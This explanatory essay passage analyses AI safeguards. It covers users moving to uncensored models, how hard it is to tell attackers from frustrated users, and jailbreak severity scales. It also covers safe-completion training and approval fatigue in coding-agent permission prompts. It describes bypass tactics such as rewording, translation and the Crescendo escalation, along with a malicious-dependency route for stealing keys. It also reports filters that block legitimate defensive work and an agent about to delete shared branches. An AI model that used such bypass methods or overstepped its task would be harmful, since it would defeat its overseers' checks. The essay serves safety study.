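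To separate supply from demand, researchers would also need to count applications built on ordinary open-weight models. If those grew just as fast, the rise in uncensored ones would mean only that more people were running models on their own computers. A growing uncensored share would be better evidence that people wanted fewer refusals. Even then, those people might not have come from ChatGPT or Claude. Developers make uncensored models by removing refusals from open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, so some users may have found the original versions too strict.

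Demand clearly plays some part. The account that makes the most copies takes requests from the public, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. Venice.ai, a commercial service, commissioned an uncensored model from Dolphin's creator and sells online access to uncensored models. Its customers need no special hardware, so leaving a guarded chatbot takes little more than opening an account.

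Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted far more uncensored models, 11,598, by tracing how models on Hugging Face descend from one another and from particular training datasets. Twenty-five had more than a million downloads each, and Mistral-7B-v0.1 had over 19 million. But Mistral-7B-v0.1's developer released it without any safeguards to remove, and people could have downloaded it as a starting point for all sorts of projects, so its popularity is poor evidence that refusals drive people away.

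Lin and colleagues found direct evidence of criminal interest in uncensored models. Three underground forums had 32 related listings, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members gave newcomers scripts and instructions for building cheap substitutes for criminal chatbots such as WormGPT. Some people with harmful aims therefore know about the alternatives and can get help to use them. The listings don't show how many of these people had tried a guarded chatbot first.

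### How much harm moves elsewhere?

Suppose a company tightens a filter and stops 20 harmful attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. Sixty per cent of them move to an uncensored model, which is half as useful for the purpose. The 12 attempts that move then do as much harm as 6 of the original ones, and harm falls by

20 − (20 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 14.

These numbers are invented. The share of refused users who switch models is especially uncertain, because none of the studies of votes, chat logs or uncensored models tracks which model people use after a refusal. Researchers could estimate this roughly by checking whether downloads of uncensored models rise in the weeks after a popular chatbot tightens its filter.

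| Share of attempts that move | Usefulness of the alternative | Fall in harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | Half | 14 |
| 60% | Equal | 8 |
| 90% | Half | 11 |
| 90% | Equal | 2 |

Harm falls in every row. Displacement cancels the benefit only if everyone moves to something equally good, or if people do more harm after moving than before. They might do more harm because an uncensored model won't refuse their other requests either. In the first row, the filter would backfire if each attempt that moved led to more than three successful ones on the new model (12 × 0.5 × 3.3 ≈ 20).

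How useful the alternative is depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the average lag at three months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026.

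A lag in months can't be converted directly into a fraction of usefulness, because usefulness depends on the task. Older models can already write a fake email from a bank, so an open-weight model is about as useful for that as the newest closed one. It is useless for an attack that only the newest model can carry out. "Half" therefore makes most sense as an average. Of the 12 attempts that move, an open-weight model could perhaps help with 6.

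The average also changes with time. If open-weight models catch up in six or seven months, the 6 attempts that were out of reach become possible, and the reduction in harm shrinks from 14 to 8. By then, closed models will probably have new abilities that need guarding. A filter on the newest model is best seen as a delay, and its value depends on how others use the time. In cybersecurity, half a year may be long enough to find and fix many of the flaws an attacker would have used.

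Epoch AI's figures describe the best open-weight models, which need expensive hardware. The models people usually uncensor are much smaller. About 41% of those Garcia and colleagues found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good laptop. An attacker who can afford only a laptop is therefore further behind than Epoch AI's figures indicate, but a well-funded one can rent hardware to run a much better model.

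The calculation so far omits harmless users who leave because of false blocks. Most will do no harm with an uncensored model, but suppose 1,000 leave and 0.5% of them later make a harmful attempt that the guarded chatbot would have stopped. If the uncensored model is half as useful, those five attempts do 2.5 attempts' worth of harm, which reduces the filter's benefit from 14 to 11.5. At that rate, about 5,600 departures would cancel the benefit.

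Harmless users can also improve the alternative by paying for subscriptions, reporting faults and writing guides for beginners, and attackers can use the improved product too. If this raised the alternative's usefulness from 0.5 to 0.6, harm would fall by 12.8 instead of 14. On the other hand, a good alternative limits the damage from false blocks. Without a capable open-weight model, Hugging Face's team would have had a harder time investigating the attack.

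When people leave, the company also loses the chance to monitor them. On its own service, it can look for suspicious patterns, close accounts and learn about new methods of attack. It can't see what someone does with a model on his own computer. That privacy helped Hugging Face protect sensitive data, but it also helps criminals hide what they're doing. Similarly, if an employer's approved assistant refuses harmless work and an employee turns to a personal account on another service, the employer can no longer see what she shares.

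Suppose that, without the stricter filter, the company would have caught 5 of the 20 attempts by reviewing accounts before any harm was done, leaving 15 to succeed. With the stricter filter, 12 attempts still move to the uncensored model, where they do 6 attempts' worth of harm that the company can't see. The filter then reduces harm by 9 attempts' worth, compared with 14 if monitoring would have caught nobody. The company could recover some of the difference if the blocked requests helped it identify attackers.

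A fallback to an older model gives people less reason to leave than a refusal does. Fable 5 users whose blocked questions went to Opus 4.8 didn't have to look for another service, and Anthropic could still monitor the conversation. This works only for requests Anthropic is willing to let the older model answer. If a request is too dangerous for either model, Anthropic has to refuse it, and the user may go elsewhere.

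## Can a safeguard tell a frustrated user from an attacker?

Monitoring helps a company only if the company can use it to identify dangerous users. A novelist who rewords a refused request for a murder scene and a criminal who rewords a refused request for malware leave similar records of a blocked request followed by another attempt. Because attackers are rare, even a very accurate filter will block more people like the novelist than attackers.

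### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Half of the flagged attackers then reword their request, as do a quarter of the flagged harmless users. All of these rates are assumptions.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Malicious share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
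| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged, then reworded | 48 | 2,500 | 1.9% |

Although the detector classifies the great majority of requests correctly, about 99 in 100 flagged requests are harmless because harmless requests outnumber malicious ones 10,000 to 1.

Persistence adds little. Attackers in this example are twice as likely to reword as harmless users are, so rewording doubles the odds that a flagged user is an attacker:

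(95 ÷ 9,999) × (0.5 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 0.019.

If every further attempt doubled the odds again, attackers would outnumber harmless users after the seventh. But by then fewer than one of the original 100 attackers would still be trying, so a company that waited for this much evidence would catch almost nobody. Later attempts would probably also be weaker evidence than the first, because anyone who has already reworded a request three times is stubborn, whether she is an attacker or a harmless user.

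How someone rewords a request is better evidence of an attack than the fact that they reworded it. Kumari's *Explained* lists coded language, unusual spellings and translation among the ways people disguise a forbidden request. But suppose 1% of flagged users were attackers, and they were 50 times as likely as the harmless ones to use one of these tactics. About two-thirds of the flagged users who used it would still be harmless, and some of those who switched languages would just be more comfortable in the other one.

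A lower false-alarm rate would help much more. If the detector flagged 0.01% of harmless requests instead of 1%, nearly half of the flagged requests would be malicious. The original detector would do as well on a topic where 1 request in 100 was malicious. A flag can therefore be weak evidence of malice across a whole chatbot but much stronger evidence on a subject that few honest people ask about.

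### When every bypass counts as an attack

Public statistics on jailbreaks often mix these groups. A count of successful bypasses might include the novelist's murder scene, a working computer virus and a harmless request that the filter should have allowed. Anthropic separates minor jailbreaks, which only get answers from the safety margin, from narrow ones, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them.

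People can also describe the same incident very differently. CNAS, a Washington think tank, said in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks from Fable 5. Anthropic described the Amazon bypass as routine defensive work. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a list of software flaws is useful both for repairing a program and for attacking it.

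Counting only serious bypasses is one way to improve the statistics. The research nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak only if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biological weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reported 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one on Grok cost about $58, while more than $14,200 of searching found none on Claude or GPT.

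These figures are much better evidence of danger than a count of reworded prompts would be. But like a miss rate, they don't measure how many harmless requests a model refuses. Fable 5 still had its original, very broad biology filter when FAR.AI published the figures in July 2026.

Mistaking a frustrated user for an attacker does more damage when a company acts against the person. In the invented example, banning everyone who reworded a flagged request would remove 48 attackers and 2,500 harmless users. Appeals could restore some of those accounts, but users would have to convince the company of what they meant, often with only their messages as evidence.

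Companies can gather better evidence before they close an account. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found them through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. Investigators can look at what someone did over weeks, which should separate a criminal from a frustrated programmer better than one refused prompt can. But the number of bans doesn't show how many were mistaken. Someone outside the team would have to review a random sample to find out, including accounts whose owners never appealed.

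People who test safeguards in good faith are especially easy to mistake for attackers, because they deliberately do what attackers do. A clear way to report jailbreaks would help developers tell them apart. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, developers often don't provide one, and its contributors had to contact people they knew on the right teams. The contributors found that Anthropic had an open reporting channel for cybersecurity but a restricted programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They attributed the difference to outside pressure after the Fable 5 suspension, not to the severity of the risks.

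Even without a penalty, a refusal can treat the user as a wrongdoer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the justifications in their refusals. Most models usually cited ethical reasons rather than company rules or their own limitations, which puts the blame on the person asking. Because the prompts were harmful, the results don't show how models word mistaken refusals. But if they use the same language in every refusal, most of the people they reproach may have done nothing wrong.

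### Defenders who do what attackers do

Some requests are the same whether they come from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic divided cybersecurity work into four categories in its July 2026 description of Fable 5's filters. It blocks the most dangerous uses, such as writing ransomware, for everyone. It intends to allow clearly benign ones, such as debugging and analysing logs after an attack. The other two categories contain work that either an attacker or a defender might do.

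The riskier of these includes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. Anthropic says the difference between this and a crime is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier that reads only the conversation can't verify either. Anthropic therefore expects to block such work for all Fable 5 users until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

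The less risky category includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic doesn't consider this work highly concerning but still blocks a large fraction of it as part of the safety margin. The prohibited list also includes techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading antivirus software. The filter blocks kinds of work that attackers would find useful rather than identifying attackers, so honest professionals lose access too.

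### When blocking at 1% precision is right

Strict filters may still be justified even if all of this arithmetic is correct. Attackers have a reason to imitate honest users, so any sign of innocence that a filter accepts soon becomes less reliable. If a chatbot answers questions about overdoses for people who say they are nurses, an attacker can get the same answers by claiming to be one. The company can't check this claim from the conversation, although identity checks might help.

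Attackers can also begin with harmless questions and gradually lead a model towards restricted content. Kumari describes one such technique, Crescendo, which Microsoft identified. Microsoft reported that it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. A student who becomes more curious about a subject might ask much the same opening questions.

As Saltzer and Schroeder warned, a mistaken permission can also go unnoticed, since an attacker who gets what he wants has no reason to complain. Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that report by the security blog ai.rud.is. A company that responds only to complaints will tend to loosen its filters too far.

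The strongest consideration is the cost of a miss. If *p* is the share of flagged requests that are malicious, blocking does more good than harm when

harm prevented per malicious request ÷ cost of a false block > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*.

At 1% precision, the right-hand side is 99. In the invented example, where precision is slightly lower, it is about 105. If each false block takes 10 minutes of a harmless user's time, catching one attacker takes 105 × 10 minutes, or about 17.5 hours, of other people's time. A ransomware attack on a hospital does far more harm than the loss of those hours.

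Most blocks on attackers don't prevent an attack, because the attacker lacks the skill to carry it out or can get the same help elsewhere. If only one block in 1,000 prevents an attack, that attack has to do at least 17,500 hours' worth of harm, or nearly nine years of full-time work, to justify the false blocks. An engineered disease that kills thousands of people would easily do that much harm, but a fake bank email, which older models can already write, probably wouldn't.

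This argument is stronger for blocking requests than for punishing people. Suppose a harmless user who is banned loses 20 hours of work. Even among people who reworded a flagged request, there are about 53 harmless users for each attacker, so banning them all would have to prevent harm equivalent to more than 1,050 hours of work per attacker to outweigh that loss. A ban is also less likely than a block to prevent harm, because a determined attacker can open another account. A company could reasonably block a question about viruses at 1% precision, but it would need far better evidence to close the user's account.

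A very large assumed harm can justify almost any number of false alarms, so the company should have some evidence that its answers would contribute to that harm. The formula also compares the filter only with having no filter. A more precise filter might prevent the same attacks while blocking fewer biologists.

### Judging the answer instead of the asker

A company can avoid some of the guesswork about a user's intent by asking whether the answer would be dangerous no matter who received it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained models to do this.

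OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, failed to respond consistently when asked for the electrical figures needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. It gave detailed figures when the question read like a dry engineering problem, but refused when the same question began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". The wording changed o3's estimate of the user's intent, but the information would have been equally useful to someone building a bomb.

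A safe completion gives as much help as the safety rules allow. In the first stage of training, a model reads the rules for a topic and chooses between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. OpenAI removes the rules from the resulting examples and trains the new model on them, so that it learns to apply the rules without having them in front of it. In the second stage, the model practises and receives a reward for each answer:

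*r* = *h* × *s*.

Here *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it follows the safety rules, both from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. With invented scores, three answers to the firework question might compare as follows:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The full electrical figures | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
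| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Safety standards and a checklist for the supplier | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

GPT-5 gave an answer like the third. OpenAI also changed the rules to depend on whether an answer would make it materially easier to do harm. A model can give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, for example, but not a procedure. Intent still matters when the user reveals it. If he says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse even information it would give to others.

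Yuan and colleagues tested the method with about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects. They trained two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve a good or a bad purpose, and about as safe on the others. The safety gains were larger in a second comparison, between GPT-5 and o3, but those models also differed in many other ways.

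Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model had written them. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other more helpful 30%.

The new models' mistakes were usually less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

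The results are less impressive for frustrated users. In the controlled experiment, an automated grader found only small gains in helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts, but a gain of more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. Part of that larger gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. The grader also tended to label ambiguous prompts malicious, so some of the prompts in that group may have come from honest users. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself.

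A licensed firework technician who asks for ignition figures still gets only the same general answer as a bomb-maker, plus a suggestion to consult the manufacturer's data. Safe completions don't distinguish him from an attacker any better, but the mistake wastes less of his time. If a partial answer cuts the time lost to each false block from 10 minutes to 5, the time lost for each attacker caught in the earlier example falls from 17.5 hours to under 9.

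An attacker could also collect harmless information from several conversations and combine it into something harmful. Yuan and colleagues graded each answer separately, so their tests don't measure this risk. To detect it, a company would have to look across a user's conversations, which again requires judging intent.

OpenAI used the method to train GPT-5 in 2025. Offering alternatives has since become common across the industry, though models may have learned to do so through different training. Li and colleagues found that the 16 models softened refusals mainly by offering or providing something safer. Some systems, including Fable 5, still use filters that block whole requests.

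### Ranking bypasses by danger

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber article for security professionals, reports that Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST has published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. Companies and governments therefore need to agree on which bypasses deserve an urgent response. They had no common scale for judging urgency when the Amazon report reached Washington.

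Anthropic published a draft of one in July 2026, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It scores a technique on four questions:

- Capability gain: how far does the technique take an attacker beyond the tools he already has?
- Breadth: how many different attacks does it help with?
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

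The total places the bypass in one of five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each band is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if they think the scores underestimate the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass gets CJS-0.

In one hypothetical case, a programmer rewords her blocked request, and the model finds a flaw in her code that free scanning tools also find. In another, someone publishes a prompt that makes a model discover unknown flaws and write working attacks on many kinds of software.

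| | Programmer's rewording | Published attack prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | None | Very high |
| Breadth | One flaw | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Low, since she would have to write the attack herself | High, since it works on the first try |
| Discoverability | High, since anyone might reword a request this way | High, since it is public |
| Result | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

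The programmer's bypass ranks lowest because it gave her nothing dangerous. It would rank just as low for a criminal, so nobody has to guess why she reworded her request. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would also rank at or near the bottom, since every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit.

A jailbreak's severity rating can fall as security tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would rank as CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

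The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has since released version 1.0 of a very similar scheme, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores nearly the same four qualities from 0 to 3, and the capability gain score limits how high or low the final rating can go. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic would score zero for capability gain if that person could buy an equally good attack on the black market. The Forum advises against relying on the framework yet and is taking comments until December 21. Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the framework was based on Anthropic's draft.

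Not every scale measures danger in this way. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI models, scores a technique out of 10 based on how many companies and models it affects, how many subjects it works on, and how closely the output matches what the tester wanted. A technique that worked everywhere would score 10 even if it produced only information from a public library. The score can help a company decide which weakness in its training to fix, but it is a poor measure of how much an attacker gains.

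Resilient Cyber mainly criticizes Anthropic's draft for leaving out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a shop's customer-service chatbot but an emergency in an agent that controls the shop's computers. Resilient Cyber also doubts that outsiders will trust a scale maintained by the companies whose models it grades. Anthropic's own tests of the Amazon bypass raise the same doubt.

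A moving baseline also makes each company's score depend on how well the others guard their models. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from Grok by spending $58 to find a jailbreak, a Fable 5 jailbreak that gives the same help adds little. The low score would be accurate, but if every company postponed repairs because of such scores, the help would remain available from all of them.

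## Why do people approve almost everything an agent asks?

A permission prompt, unlike a refusal, relies on the user's judgement, so it protects her only if she denies the actions she should. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, approve 97% of these prompts. They may have stopped reading the prompts, or nearly everything the agent asks to do may be fine.

### What a prompt asks the user to judge

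The user has to work out what an action will do and whether she wants it done. The first task can be easy or almost impossible, depending on the command.

| Command in the prompt | What approval allows |
| --- | --- |
| `rm draft.txt` | Deletes one file, called draft.txt |
| `python3 setup.py` | Runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains |
| `cargo build` | Builds a program, and runs any set-up scripts in the outside code it uses |

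A programmer can understand the first command at a glance. The second is just as short, but she would have to open the file to know what she was approving. The third is routine for anyone who programs in Rust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how malicious outside code could use it to read the key that lets her log in to other computers, while the prompt showed only the familiar command.

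Long commands are hard to judge for a different reason. In another of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. The prompt showed a string of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched for the old and new words. One option was to approve it and never be asked again about `sed -i`, the part that edits files. A user who chose that to get a harmless edit done would also have given up a check on later edits.

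Even when an approval prompt describes exactly what an agent will do, only the user knows whether that is what they meant. Anthropic recorded a case in which someone asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project. The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine.

### Earlier warnings that people dismissed

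Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. Researchers studied it in security warnings long before agents existed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a field study of more than 25 million browser warnings, found that people clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty website certificates. They clicked through only a third of Firefox's equivalent warnings, and fewer than a quarter of either browser's malware and phishing warnings.

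So people do not dismiss every warning, and a warning's design probably affects how often they dismiss it. False alarms also matter. Nearly all the certificate warnings that Herley considered were false, so clicking through was usually right.

People can also approve requests without understanding them. Android used to show users a list of an app's permissions before they installed it. Felt and colleagues reported in 2012 that only 17% of their participants paid attention to this list, and that 3% of those surveyed could correctly answer three questions about what the permissions meant.

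An agent's prompts require more judgement than those lists did. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the Android studies concerned access to particular resources, whereas a coding agent chooses its own commands as it works. The user therefore has to judge what each command will do and whether it fits the task she gave the agent, often while thinking about something else.

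### How people answer Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of prompts and described the problem as approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%. Anthropic did not explain the increase. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have improved and proposed fewer actions worth denying.

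The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, a much higher rate than for permission prompts, so they evidently don't approve everything. A plan describes the work in ordinary language and arrives when the user is deciding what she wants, whereas a permission prompt interrupts work she has already agreed to. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so comparing the two rates is a poor way to judge how carefully people look for danger.

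Many users arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets Claude Code run some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Anthropic reported that 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run any code, which gives Claude Code nearly the same freedom. It is unclear whether these two percentages refer to all users or only to those with rules.

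About a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 97% approval rate therefore leaves out many actions that users had approved in advance.

People who turn off approval prompts can still supervise the agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic analysis found that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each step in advance, while experienced users watch and step in when something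 goes wrong.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, independently supports part of this. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and more often waited for it to finish and then told it to correct something. Correcting the agent afterwards is a reasonable way to supervise coding, since the user can undo changes, but it doesn't work for actions that do immediate damage, such as sending a password to a stranger.

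### What an approval rate can't show

A perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of an agent's requests if 97% of the requested actions were safe and wanted, so a 97% approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness.

The approval rate is even less informative when danger is rare, because careful and careless users can have almost the same rate. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous. Someone who denied only the dangerous ones would approve 99.99% of prompts, and someone who approved every prompt without reading it would approve 100%. A user who denies 3% of prompts here denies 300 for every dangerous one she meets, so nearly all her denials must be for other reasons, such as a disagreement about how to do the work.

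*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes better evidence for judging whether human approval is a real control, including how long people take to answer, how often they edit or reject an action, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. The evidence would also include planted tests, in which reviewers receive a faulty proposal that the system blocks before it can take effect.

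The same assumed danger rate shows why attention is hard to sustain. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. A user who gets 100 prompts a day and reads each for 5 seconds spends a little over 8 minutes a day on them. Between one dangerous command and the next, she reads for

10,000 × 5 seconds = 50,000 seconds ≈ 14 hours.

Those 14 hours are spread over 100 working days, or about five months. In that time she sees 9,999 prompts that she could have safely approved without looking, and each one makes checking seem less necessary.

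If she always spots the dangerous command, reading saves her time whenever the damage would have taken more than 14 hours to repair. That is unlikely for a practice project with a recent backup, but quite likely for a company's customer records. If she spots only one dangerous command in seven, she reads for nearly 100 hours for each one she stops. Both figures assume that one command in 10,000 is dangerous, which is an invented rate. At one in 1,000, the 14-hour threshold falls to 1.4 hours.

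Some loss of attention may therefore be a sensible response to a good record. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tried to separate sensible trust from habit in a related setting, human review of agent-written code. Over time, approval rose and reviewers wrote 28% fewer comments. Those whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The study favours habituation as the explanation, on the grounds that reviewers who had only become more trusting would have kept inspecting the code as closely.

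That argument is not conclusive, because better code needs fewer comments and a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent can reasonably spend less time checking it. According to the study itself, some of the reduced effort may have been rational. Researchers would have to show people a dangerous action to find out whether they would still notice it.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic did this in 2026, when it was preparing to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, a safety classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic wanted to know whether the classifier was at least as safe as a typical user.

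It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

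The testers denied the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often only one of them caught the danger, and the remaining cases follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester denied it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers added very little to the classifier. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 the classifier stopped alone, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

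Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance did not change with session length.

This fall is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small share of the misses. Early in the session, testers already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had done as well throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Testers may also have brought a habit of approving from their ordinary work, failed to understand the commands, or not cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs.

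The fall may also have more than one cause. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

With 1,053 testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by about two percentage points, but nowhere near enough to reach 89%. The more serious doubts are about what the experiment measured.

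Anthropic was assessing its own product just before making it the default, and it had commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. It reported that business customers using auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project). An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which makes the results more credible, but Anthropic's announcement does not list the dangerous commands. A company that builds a classifier to recognise certain dangers is likely to think of similar ones when deciding what counts as clearly dangerous.

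The testers were also paid to work in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose, so they had less reason to stop a harmful command than a developer whose own database it would delete. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and a command unrelated to their task should have been easy to notice. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

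The comparison also omits the share of safe commands that the classifier blocked in the same sessions. Without that false alarm rate, the 89% means little, as with a chatbot's miss rate. In an earlier test on its own employees' work, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions. If that rate held for the testers' sessions, the classifier did not reach 89% by blocking indiscriminately.

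Finally, we can learn little about the most careful users from an average. Anthropic itself wrote that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression". The experiment is good evidence that a company should not count on the average user to catch a rare danger in a stream of technical prompts, but it doesn't show that people can't catch one.

### When people do say no

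People did much better in an experiment that made the prompts easier to judge. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 Americans from outside the software industry, who supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had set and 7 went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language.

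The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They approved about 73% of all prompts and took about 8 seconds over each. Their decisions also depended on the action, as 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

The contrast with 13.6% is large, but the two studies differ in almost every respect. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were ones they hadn't asked for, so they were often reminded that refusing was sometimes right. The unwanted actions were also mostly minor, and some people may have wanted the travel insurance. The results suggest that people can screen an agent's actions reasonably well when they understand the question and the answer is often no, but neither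 is true for someone who answers 100 technical prompts a day.

In another group in the same experiment, fewer prompts did not go with more careful decisions. These 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that the assistant asked about. The people who had to answer every prompt approved 40.3%, although they saw an average of 18 prompts, compared with about 11 for the rule-setters.

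Some of this difference could arise because participants who set "never" for private information got no prompts about it, so the answers came from people less opposed to the assistant reading it. But approval was also higher for unrequested spending and publishing, where hardly anyone had chosen "never" or "allow". After setting the rules, people may have felt they had already dealt with the danger.

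### Who reads the prompts?

Developers' own accounts suggest that many read permission requests selectively. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

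About three-quarters of them said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, but it works only if the prompt makes the danger visible, and a harmful `cargo build` doesn't look unusual or destructive.

A third of those surveyed admitted they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since people tend to overstate how careful they are and may not notice a gradual change. One interviewee thought careful review would defeat the purpose of using an agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had stopped caring once the requests began to look alike.

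Developers who review their agents' code carefully do not seem to be more careful about permission prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not reliably different from the 67% among everyone else. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal what the agent did while writing it, such as reading a file of passwords.

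Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to their files were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands. They may be more cautious in general, or having something specific to look at may help.

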